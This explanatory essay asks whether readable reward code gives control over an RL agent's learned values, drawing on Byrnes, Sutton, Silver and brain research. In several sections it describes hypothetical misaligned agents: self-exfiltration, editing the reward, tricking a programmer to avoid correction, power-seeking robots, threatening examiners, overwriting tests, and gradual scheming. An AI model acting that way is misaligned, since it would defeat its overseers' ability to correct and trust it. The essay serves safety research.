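# Whether readable, editable reward code gives control over an agent's learned values

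## From reward code to learned values

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour actions that have brought it more reward. Nobody shows it the right action, whereas in supervised learning a system learns from examples that people have labelled.

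A reward function is the rule that turns events into a numerical reward. Programmers often write it by hand in a few lines, such as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. This is called reward code, and a person can read and change it. A reward function can also be a trained network, called a reward model, for instance one that has learned to imitate human ratings. A person who inspects a reward model sees only numerical weights.

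A small change to reward code can alter almost everything the agent later does. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, illustrates this in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. Swapping the plus and minus signs in its reward code would make the same training produce an expert at losing. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes replacing every reward with zero in the related program MuZero, which would then make random moves forever.

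An agent usually decides what to do using values it has learned from experience, without consulting its reward code. These values can differ from the code, so editing the code may give less control over the agent than it seems to.

### The parts of the agent

Suppose an agent starts in a room, walks down a corridor and finds a berry at the end. The room, the corridor and the berry make up its environment. Its reward code is one line that gives 1 for reaching the berry and 0 for anything else.

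The agent also has a value function, or critic, which is a learned estimate of how much future reward each situation will bring. Reward and value can easily differ. The corridor gives no reward, but an agent that has learned that it leads to the berry should value it highly. The actor picks actions. When events turn out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat what it just did, and when they turn out worse, less likely. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what an action would lead to, such as that going through a door leads to the corridor and then to the berry. An agent with a world model can compare courses of action before trying any of them, which is called model-based planning.

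An agent's learned values are everything it actually pursues or avoids, as stored in its value function and habits. The reward code shapes these values from outside, one experience at a time.

### How a value forms

The standard method for learning a value function is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018), give its simplest form. After each step from a situation s to a next situation s′, with reward r along the way, the agent makes this update:

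V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of s. The bracketed term is the TD error, the gap between V(s) and a better estimate, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the agent closes at each step. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, and a γ of 1 means no discounting.

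The method uses a later estimate to correct an earlier one, without waiting for the final outcome. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes she is still stuck on the highway and expects the rest of the drive to take another 25. She can move her original estimate towards 50 minutes while she is still in traffic.

In the corridor example, the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and all values start at 0. On the first trip, the agent steps from the start into the corridor. It gets no reward and the corridor's value is still 0, so the error is 0 and the start's value stays at 0. The agent then reaches the berry and gets a reward of 1. The trip ends there, and an end point has value 0 by definition, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The corridor's value rises by half the error, to 0.5.

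On the second trip, the step from the start leads to the corridor, which now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the start's value rises to 0.25. At the berry, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the corridor's value rises to 0.75. On the third trip, the start's value rises to 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5 and the corridor's to 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875.

| After trip | Value of the start | Value of the corridor |
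|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The agent has never received a reward at the start. Its value of 0.5 for the start comes from its estimate for the corridor, and lags one trip behind that estimate. The reward code mentions neither place. To work out the 0.5, a reader of the code would also need to know the learning rate, the number of trips and that the agent went down the corridor. An agent with the same code that had never left the room would value the corridor at 0.

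With more trips, both figures approach the correct value of 1, so the history matters less as long as the trips continue and the code doesn't change. But if a programmer made the berry worthless after the third trip, the figure at the start would still be 0.5 until further trips lowered it.

### Planning on learned values

Much of the argument about reward code and control concerns brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI that could invent technologies and run complex projects using the same broad methods as the human brain. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025) describes it as a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic reinforcement learning with a world model.

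Such an agent uses its world model to predict what a plan would bring about and its value function to judge whether that would be good, as Byrnes described in an earlier post, *My AGI Threat Model*. The reward function plays no part in rating the plan in advance. Byrnes explains in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that it corrects the value function for future plans after the agent has carried out the current one.

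The delay in correcting the value function does little harm for most plans. If the agent tries a plan and gets less reward than expected, its value function rates similar plans lower from then on. But a planner can also consider actions it has never taken, where its value function has the least experience to draw on, and for some of these, correcting the value function afterward is too late. Byrnes gives two examples, smuggling a copy of the agent out of the laboratory and editing the reward function itself.

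He bases this picture on the brain. The cortex is roughly the actor and world model together. The striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, is the critic, estimating how good or bad the current thought is. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function through innate drives such as pain and hunger. He thinks the cortex and striatum learn from scratch over a lifetime, while the genes largely fix the rest. His post *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised January 2026) assumes that the programmers of a brain-like AGI would take over the genes' role and write the reward function as source code.

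Neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain does reinforcement learning. In reply to a reader, Byrnes called the claim that it does "definitely controversial" and said that much of the disagreement comes from how broadly people define the term. He also expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex has innate modules, to reject his idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

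The best evidence in favour comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount the recordings by Schultz, Dayan and Montague in monkeys. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded behaved like a TD error, firing more at an unexpected reward, not reacting to a fully expected one, and firing less when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. When researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in rats at the right moment, the animals learned about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) treats brief bursts of dopamine activity as a teaching signal that updates values. But dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many do not resemble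 a TD error. In one part of the striatum, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the classical theory does not predict. Dudhabhate and Costa count the original finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but describe an open debate over whether to extend the theory, revise it or replace it.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven behavioural datasets with 594 participants who had to learn which of three actions went with each of several stimuli. A standard reinforcement learner becomes less likely to repeat a choice each time it fails. But in four of the five datasets that tested people on six stimuli at once, people no longer avoided their past mistakes when they had that many to learn. The model that fitted best combined a fast, limited working memory with a slow, habit-like process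 that strengthens whatever the person did, right or wrong. Neither process is reinforcement learning, but together they learn to choose well, which may be why earlier studies mistook the combination for reinforcement learning. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question the assumptions behind many of the simple models.

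These are small laboratory tasks, and they hardly settle how a person comes to value a friendship. People could also build an actor-critic machine even if the brain isn't one. But the findings limit how far results from rats and people can stand in for results from an AI that nobody has built. If some human behaviour grows by repetition alone, reward affects it only indirectly, by influencing what people do often.

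### Two ways to miss

There are two gaps between what a programmer wants and what the agent ends up valuing. The first is between the programmer's intention and the reward code, and the second is between that code and the values the agent learns.

Specification gaming means scoring highly on the reward function in a way its author did not want. In a well-known case, programmers wanted a boat in the video game Coast Runners to race around the course, but the reward function counted points, and the boat collected them by spinning in circles while on fire. The learning worked, but the code rewarded the wrong behavior. The alignment literature also calls this outer misalignment.

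Goal misgeneralization (or inner misalignment) means that the agent's learned values matched the reward in training but depart from it in new situations. In Byrnes's clearest example, a person who has never taken a highly addictive drug refuses it for fear of addiction. The brain's reward function would give a large reward for taking the drug, but the person's value function rates the plan as bad, and that rating determines the choice. The refusal is wise, but it still counts as misgeneralization from the perspective of whoever wrote the reward function, because the agent is turning down what the function rewards. This example is less clear-cut than the boat, though. A person who expects addiction to end in years of misery may be forecasting lifetime reward accurately, in which case their values have not departed from the reward.

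Learned values that faithfully follow imperfect reward code are no safer than the code. Closing the second gap, between the code and the learned values, can even make the agent worse from the programmer's point of view. Byrnes points out that if the value function came to predict reward perfectly, it would give a very high rating to any plan for seizing control of the reward signal and setting it to the maximum.

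### Four questions about control

"Control" over values through reward code covers several different abilities, and a programmer can have one without the others.

In Byrnes's scenario, the reward code is readable. He expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to contain a "reward function slot" that programmers can fill with whatever they like. Some designs would not put legible text there. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a reward model, a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs the reward. For a user who asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

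Predicting the agent's values in the corridor example required its history as well as the reward code. In a larger agent, even the full history leaves room for doubt, because many different value functions fit the same record of rewards and differ only on plans the agent has not yet tried. If programmers penalise an agent whenever they catch it lying, it may come to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught, and the record so far is consistent with both. Byrnes, who is more hopeful, expects an agent that keeps learning in the real world to settle into patterns that depend on its reward function and on that world, with little trace of its "childhood environment". If learning stops early, however, the end state also depends on the order of the agent's experiences.

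If an agent keeps learning throughout its working life, an edit to its reward code leaves its existing values in place, and the new code can change them only through new experience. This is easy to overlook in current practice, where researchers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off, alter the reward function or the environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this routine "the usual agent debugging loop". If they start again with an untrained agent, none of the old agent's values remain for the edit to change.

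An agent that can foresee a change to its reward code may resist it, because it judges the change by its current values, which are the ones the programmers want to replace. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop. If she rewrites its goals, a cure becomes less likely, so the AGI would rather trick her than let her do it. Early in training, the agent cannot act on such a motive because its value function starts out random and it is too incompetent to interfere. Byrnes hopes that by the time it is competent enough, it will also understand and endorse the process that corrects it. He calls the transition between these two stages "terrifying", and nothing in the reward code guarantees that the agent will endorse correction before it is able to resist it.

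## What reading the reward code tells you

Byrnes would like people to be able to read the reward function of a brain-like AGI. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that the design he is least pessimistic about looks like "more or less legible Python code". The main alternative is a reward model like those AI companies use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate many of a language model's answers thumbs up or thumbs down, a second network learns to predict those ratings, and the language model then trains to get high scores from that network. Byrnes thinks this method is "doomed" for a brain-like AGI.

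### The case for readable code

A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, so its scores can be badly wrong for inputs very different from those examples. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to find the inputs with mistakenly high scores and pursue them relentlessly. Current language models do this clumsily, producing nonsense such as one word over and over if training pushes them too hard towards a high score. Developers use various restraints to keep training from going that far. A better planner would think ahead about how to get high scores, including how to get around people who stood in the way.

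He hopes that a small, readable reward function could steer a large, unreadable learner. He expects the agent's world model to be inscrutable in any design, because it has to hold more facts than anyone will enter by hand, such as that tyres are usually black and garbage trucks are often blue.

Reward models exist because many aims are hard to write down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning the reward function from user feedback, so that agents behave as their users intend. A person can often recognise a good summary of a novel without being able to define one. *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a similar problem in young songbirds, which need to learn to sing well. The thought "I want to be able to sing well" is too complicated for their genes to locate in the brain and reward. Programmers face the same difficulty and usually reward a measurable proxy for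 what they want.

Readable reward code can also assign badly wrong scores. Byrnes told Shapira that the Go-playing program AlphaGo and nearly all standard reinforcement learning environments have simple, legible reward functions. He said that giving such a function to a powerful agent in the real world would be catastrophically dangerous. For instance, an agent rewarded for winning a race has a reason to stop people from switching it off before the finish. Shapira doubted that any Python reward function would turn out well. Byrnes replied that he has no good plan yet, but that people are at least sometimes nice, and he thinks relatively simple social rewards in the brain make them so.

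Readable code lets people try to work out what it favours before they train anything on it. AlphaZero with its reward signs swapped is an easy case. Anyone who knows the rules of the board game can predict from one line of code that the program will learn to lose, though not which moves it will make. But the prediction also depends on conditions outside that line: the rules define winning, the program can only make legal moves, and the training method is known to work. Few of these conditions hold for an agent acting in the real world.

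Byrnes also complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers have neglected what to put in that line. He estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is on how to maximise it.

### Different code, same best behaviour

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy is the one that collects the highest total discounted reward. Very different pieces of reward code can have the same best policy.

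Suppose a goal lies three steps away along a row of squares. Reaching it pays 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward comes on the third step, so from the start it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. An untrained agent may wander for a long time before it stumbles on the goal, so programmers often add small rewards for progress, a practice they call shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a way to do this without changing which policy is best. The programmer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for the end of the episode. Each step from s to s′ then earns this extra reward:

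F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials in the middle of the route cancel. Entering a square adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the potential, discounted by one more factor of γ. This leaves only −Φ of the starting square, which is the same for every route from that square, so the ranking of the routes stays the same.

For the row of squares, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 after one step and 0.6 after two. The reward is now 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 for the first step, 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 for the second, and 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the last. The discounted total is 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.81, the same as before.

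| | At the start | One step along | Two steps along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the next step, original code | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for the next step, shaped code | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Correct value of the square, original code | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correct value of the square, shaped code | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Once fully trained, both agents would walk straight to the goal, though a person comparing the two programs might think that one cares only about arriving and the other about making progress. Their value functions would rise towards the goal with the original code but fall with the shaped code, where the agent has already collected part of its reward along the way. So even someone who could read the agent's values directly would need the reward code to interpret them.

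The guarantee covers only the best policy. Shaping is meant to change how quickly an agent learns, so if training stops early, agents trained on the two versions of the code may well behave differently.

The formula also includes a penalty for stepping back, which is easy to leave out. An agent that steps forward gains 0.27. If it then steps back, it loses 0.3, which is 0.27 when discounted by one step, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. If the programmer kept the bonus but forgot the penalty, the agent could earn reward by pacing forever.

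### Same code, different best behaviour

The next example replaces the shaping with a tile one step from the start, in the opposite direction from the goal. The reward code has two lines, one giving 1 for reaching the goal and the other giving 0.1 each time the agent enters the tile. By stepping off the tile and back on, the agent can collect the smaller reward every second step. The episode still ends when the agent reaches the goal.

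Going straight to the goal is worth γ². Looping on the tile forever is worth 0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ²).

| Discount factor | Going to the goal | Looping on the tile | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | Loop |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.53 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.03 | Loop |

Visiting the tile a few times before heading for the goal is never worth more than the better of these two options. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, visiting once and then walking to the goal is worth 0.1 + 0.9⁴, or about 0.76.

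The best policy changes twice as the discount factor rises, at about 0.34 and again at about 0.94. Below the first value, the agent takes the tile because the goal is too far away to matter. Above the second, it takes the tile because an endless supply of small rewards is worth more than a single large one. The programmer presumably wanted the agent to reach the goal and added the tile as a minor extra. A reader can't tell from the two lines whether the agent will do that, because the discount factor is part of the learning algorithm.

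The best behavior also depends on the layout, even when the reward code stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving the goal from three steps away to eight cuts its discounted value to 0.48, and looping becomes the better choice.

Some edits that look harmless have a large effect. Suppose the programmer adds 0.1 to the reward for every step, whatever the agent does. At a discount factor of 0.9, going to the goal is now worth 1.08 and looping is worth 1.53, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent stops collecting the extra reward. Doubling every reward, however, leaves the best policy unchanged.

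So a reader has to compare total rewards for whole courses of action, including ones that nobody intended. That is easy with a handful of squares but already hard in a video game, as the Coast Runners boat showed. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* mentions two possible repairs for the boat: adding waypoints to the reward function or removing the green blocks from the course. Removing the blocks would change what the boat does even though the reward code stayed the same.

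### What the code can measure

The goal and the tile are at least unambiguous, since a program can check exactly which square the agent is on. Most of what people care about is harder to check. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". The two are the same in practice, because the penalty applies only when something detects the lie, even though the first seems like a good idea and the second a bad one.

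In a program, the rule might be a line that subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a variable named "lied" is true. Whatever sets that variable, perhaps a human reviewer or an automatic fact-checker, can only do so for lies it catches. The name "caught_lying" would therefore be more accurate, but renaming the variable wouldn't change the rewards the agent receives.

Suppose each lie earns the agent an extra 0.2 in reward, and each detected lie incurs a penalty of 1. If the checker catches half of all lies, lying lowers the agent's reward by 0.3 on average. If it catches one in ten, lying raises the reward by 0.1. The best policy is to lie whenever the chance of detection is below one in five. The code doesn't show the detection rate, which the agent can lower by choosing lies that are hard to check, so a reader who sees a penalty five times as large as the gain might reasonably expect an honest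 agent.

Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that almost all reward functions in the literature are behaviorist, and that all of these would eventually lead a powerful agent to scheme, that is, to pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. He expects this to happen gradually. The agent breaks a rule in some small, deniable way, gets what it wanted, and learns from the reward that breaking rules unnoticed is a good idea. With enough repetition, it becomes willing to do the same on a much larger scale.

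This is a prediction about a machine that nobody has built, and it assumes that the agent tells some lies that go undetected during training. An agent that learned early to avoid lying might never find out that some lies are rewarded. A reader can't tell from the code alone which of these will happen.

A reward function could respond to what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes human social drives work roughly like this, with the brain's reward function drawing on crude readings of a person's own thoughts. But reading an artificial agent's thoughts would probably take another trained network, and the reward code would then depend on something people cannot read.

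Measurement can fail even when the task is writing code. The post on *"The Era of Experience"* mentions a reward function that gives an agent points when its program passes a set of tests. The agent can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. A reader who sees "points for passing the tests" will naturally assume the tests stay as the programmer wrote them.

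### Drives for a robot

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture in which a hard-wired reward function is central. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a cost module that computes the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. The module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage to the agent, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so the intrinsic cost corresponds to the reward function and the critic to the value function.

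LeCun's longer position paper suggests that the intrinsic cost might make a legged robot feel good when standing up and bad when its battery runs low. It might also include social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise, and taking pleasure in their joy. Byrnes (2023) quotes these passages in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

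LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can corrupt it. He hopes this will keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. Immutability would also keep programmers from correcting a mistake in the module, at least while the agent is running, although another module could adjust the costs for different tasks. Unlike the fixed rule in Byrnes's picture of a brain-like AGI, LeCun's can score future situations that the world model predicts, so it can help to judge a plan before the agent carries it out.

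The first of Byrnes's two objections to LeCun's list of drives is that hunger, pain and curiosity all give a robot reasons to seek power. A robot that wants a full battery and realises that people might refuse to charge it has a reason to make sure it can recharge without their permission. Byrnes thinks removing these drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same incentive.

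Byrnes's second objection is that nobody knows how to write the social drives as code. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. In his version, human raters watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby people are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict the scores, and programmers freeze it and install it in the cost module. The visible code would be a short weighted sum with clear labels, but the network, which is again a reward model, would entirely determine what counts as "joy".

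Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they deliriously thank it for more. The network might score this scene highest for company, joy and praise, and lowest for pain. He says the robot wouldn't necessarily want to do this, just as he doesn't seek out heroin, but he sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't. The robot might also discover that films with certain odd visual textures score absurdly high, and start making them to watch on a loop. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes's post and suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the problems.

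### Rewards from measured results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which are based on the measured results of the agents' actions. At present, a human expert often judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so an agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. If people reported how a cake tasted instead of judging the recipe, the agent could learn to write better recipes than the expert's. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other possible signals, including exam results, profits, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels.

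A person could read this list but not the rule that turns it into a reward. Silver and Sutton would put that rule inside a reward model that the user's feedback keeps adjusting. They count this adjustment as a safety benefit because, if an agent began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They think people can often correct a misaligned reward function step by step, through trial and error, the way people revise the goals they set for each other, but they say nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

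In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes looks through their examples for unwanted ways to score well. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's Spanish exam results, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. If it depends on the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes argues that letting feedback choose the combination of signals doesn't solve this. If every way of combining 100 signals leads to dangerous behaviour, any combination the system chooses will be dangerous.

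These examples are persuasive about which behaviour would earn the most reward, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent would learn to want. For example, an agent too weak to threaten anyone while its values are forming can get good feedback only by being helpful, so it might come to value it. Byrnes accepts that a mismatch between the reward code and the learned values could in principle make up for a fault in the code, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen by luck. Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it.

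He asks them to publish pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for their reward function so that other people can examine it. Readable code helps most here because people can find some problems before anyone builds the agent, as with the fitness agent's tracker. But failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the agent may search through more possibilities than its critics did.

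### Written rules with a language model as the judge

Rules in ordinary language are easier to read than Python, and language model developers already train with them. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed to written specifications such as the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. A second language model interprets the document and produces the reward. In a simple version, this grader receives the rules and an answer and returns a score, and the model being trained learns to produce answers that score well.

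The reward function here consists of the rules and the grader together. If the developers replace the grader with a newer model, the same answers may get different scores even though the rules have not changed. They could also rewrite a whole paragraph of the rules without changing the scores, if the grader interprets both versions the same way.

Words such as "harmful" and "honest" leave room for interpretation. Strong training pressure will tend to push the model toward answers where the grader applies these words most generously, whether or not the people who wrote the rules would apply them that way. If the developers also keep retraining the grader on the model's recent answers, the way it applies a word may shift as those answers change.

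Five hundred lines of Python would probably reward some unintended behaviour too. Byrnes says in a footnote to *“The Era of Experience”* that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function may change the form of specification gaming but does not remove it. A person can calculate from ordinary code exactly what an event will earn, as with the tile, but has to run a grader to find out. Even if the grader scores familiar cases accurately, that may be little evidence of how it will score a strange one.

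Rules written in English can cover things that no sensor measures, such as whether an explanation is condescending. But whether a rule against lying is written in English or Python, the grader can only mark an answer down for lies it recognises.

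## Is the brain's own reward specification short and readable?

Byrnes bases much of his hope for readable reward code on the human brain, where he thinks a small set of innate drives trains a much larger learning system. Programmers could try to copy the drives that make people care about each other. How hard that would be depends partly on how long the brain's reward code is and whether anyone can read it.

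In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised January 2026), Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is no use to the animal until experience has shaped it, as with a neural network that starts with random weights. He includes the cortex and striatum, which together fill about 80 per cent of the human brain, and the cerebellum, which fills another 10 per cent. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth. In 2024 he lowered his estimate of the share that learns from scratch from about 96 per cent to "more than 90", when he stopped counting the thalamus and the pallidum. Volume is a poor guide to complexity, since a small region can hold a complicated set of rules.

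Evidence from newborns provides some support for Byrnes's hypothesis. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. One reader of his post objected that animals whose eyelids have been shut since before they could see already have cortical neurons tuned to edges at particular angles. But the hypothesis allows for learning before the eyes open, perhaps from waves of activity in the retina that act as practice images. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because an ability present at birth could be innate or learned very early.

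Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, expressed a similar view on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI researchers usually train a system to minimize one simple loss function, such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many loss functions, which train different areas and switch on at different ages. He called this "a lot of Python code". It would have to cover spiders, friends, mothers, mating, eye contact and much else.

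Such code would be short compared with everything a person learns, because it would contain nothing about particular friends or spiders, but it would not be simple. Some of it would train perception or attention without making anything rewarding, so the reward function itself may be shorter than Marblestone's phrase suggests.

Byrnes compares the innate rules to what software engineers call business logic. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026), he gives the example of tax software that attaches a certain form if a company is in California or Texas. Each line of such code is easy to follow, but nobody could work out the next one from a general principle. One of his examples from the brain is a rule for an underfed animal. It has four instructions, only one of which concerns reward: make the animal feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth,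 and dull pain.

Some of the rules also depend on how often something has happened to the animal. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and a circuit in rats raises the appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. Someone who had the full text of these rules would still need to know how many fights a mouse had won to predict how aggressive it would be.

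### How much the genome could hold

The innate rules have to come largely from DNA, so the size of the genome sets a rough upper limit on their length. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte for each base pair, four times as much as it needs.)

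The genome's 775 megabytes would hold about 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. Patel suggested that a thousand lines, one for each reward function, might be enough for the brain. Those lines would take up 40 kilobytes, or about one part in 20,000 of the genome. A million lines would also fit easily.

The real limit is lower, because the same DNA has to build the rest of the body. Marblestone pointed out that much of it goes towards making a working cell, which people share with yeast. Biologists often estimate that natural selection preserves only around a tenth of the human genome. A tenth would be 78 megabytes, or nearly two million lines, which is a long program. But this is only an upper limit, and the reward function could still be as short as Patel's thousand lines.

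The genome is tiny, however, compared with what a brain could store. If a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and identifying the neuron at the other end of a connection takes about 37 bits, a full list of the connections would take up about 460 terabytes. That is some 600,000 times the size of the genome. If only one ten-thousandth of that list recorded what a person likes and dislikes, that part would still be about 60 times the size of the genome.

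The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He concluded that genes must encode rules for wiring a brain because they cannot list every connection. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev and colleagues applied this idea to artificial networks. They used a small network to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one, given only a label for each pair of neurons. This compressed the large network by several orders of magnitude. On some tasks, the large network performed almost as well with no training of its own as a fully trained network did.

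A few rules can encode a lot of skill, so the size of the genome alone can't prove that a person's values are learned. Zador himself thinks that much of what animals can do is innate. But compression works on regular patterns, and a liking for one particular friend isn't one that genes could have picked up over generations.

Byrnes criticizes Zador for discussing the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem. He also points to the cerebellum, where about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells seem to mix nearby inputs at random. If the mixing really is random, genes can't prepare the next stage to interpret the result, so that stage has to learn. Genetically identical fruit flies do have different wiring in a comparable structure, but Byrnes is less sure about vertebrates.

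### Counting kinds of neuron

The number of neuron types the genes build is another clue to the length of the innate rules. In 2023, several teams sorted cells from whole brains by which genes were active in them. Yao and colleagues sorted about four million mouse cells into some 5,300 clusters. They found more neuron types in the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, than in the upper part, which includes the cortex. Siletti and colleagues sampled more than three million cell nuclei from three human donors and found high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain.

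Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain the pattern by the same division as Byrnes. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a few standard circuits, so they can grow by adding copies, much as engineers enlarge a network by adding layers. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits for particular jobs, with their own cell types. Chen and Macosko regard these regions as the brain's reward function. They contrast this function with AlphaZero's, which only has to check who won, whereas an animal has to avoid thirst, itch, nausea and many other dangers.

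Patel asked Marblestone why each reward would need its own cell type. Marblestone replied that genes have to distinguish two neurons to connect them without learning, most likely by giving them different surface proteins so that they form a connection when they meet. A learning circuit can start with a more generic layout and adjust its connections through experience.

A count of cell types is still a poor measure of how long the reward function is. Many of the cells in these regions control reflexes. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order and in time with breathing, but none of this is part of the reward function. The count also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Siletti and colleagues report 461 clusters or 3,313 subclusters from the same data. Cell types also might not correspond one-to-one with rules in the reward function, and the atlases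 don't show which neurons connect to each other.

Chen and Macosko describe the cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly distinct, but Yao and colleagues found that types in the lower part of the brain are more closely related to each other than those in the upper part. Chen and Macosko's paper has not been peer reviewed, and they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their interpretation is not independent support for his. The atlases are good evidence that genes build more variety into the hypothalamus and brainstem than into the cortex, but much weaker evidence of whether the reward function would fill a thousand lines or a million.

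Experiments that switch cells on are better evidence that some of them are involved in reward. Chen and Macosko list rodent studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These results suggest that the brain has many partly separate drives, which is also why a drug can sometimes change one of them, such as hunger. But they don't show what normally switches a drive on, which is what a reader of the reward function would most want to know.

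### Concepts that genes cannot locate

Some drives pose a problem that a longer genome would not solve. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot refer directly to concepts a person learns. Just as it is hard to find the concept of a tree in a trained network, the concept of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid.

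Byrnes makes the same argument about mice. Mice have an innate circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, because it is often a diving bird. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise this shape, but the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so. The genes can instead use the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain with its own crude visual system. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice.

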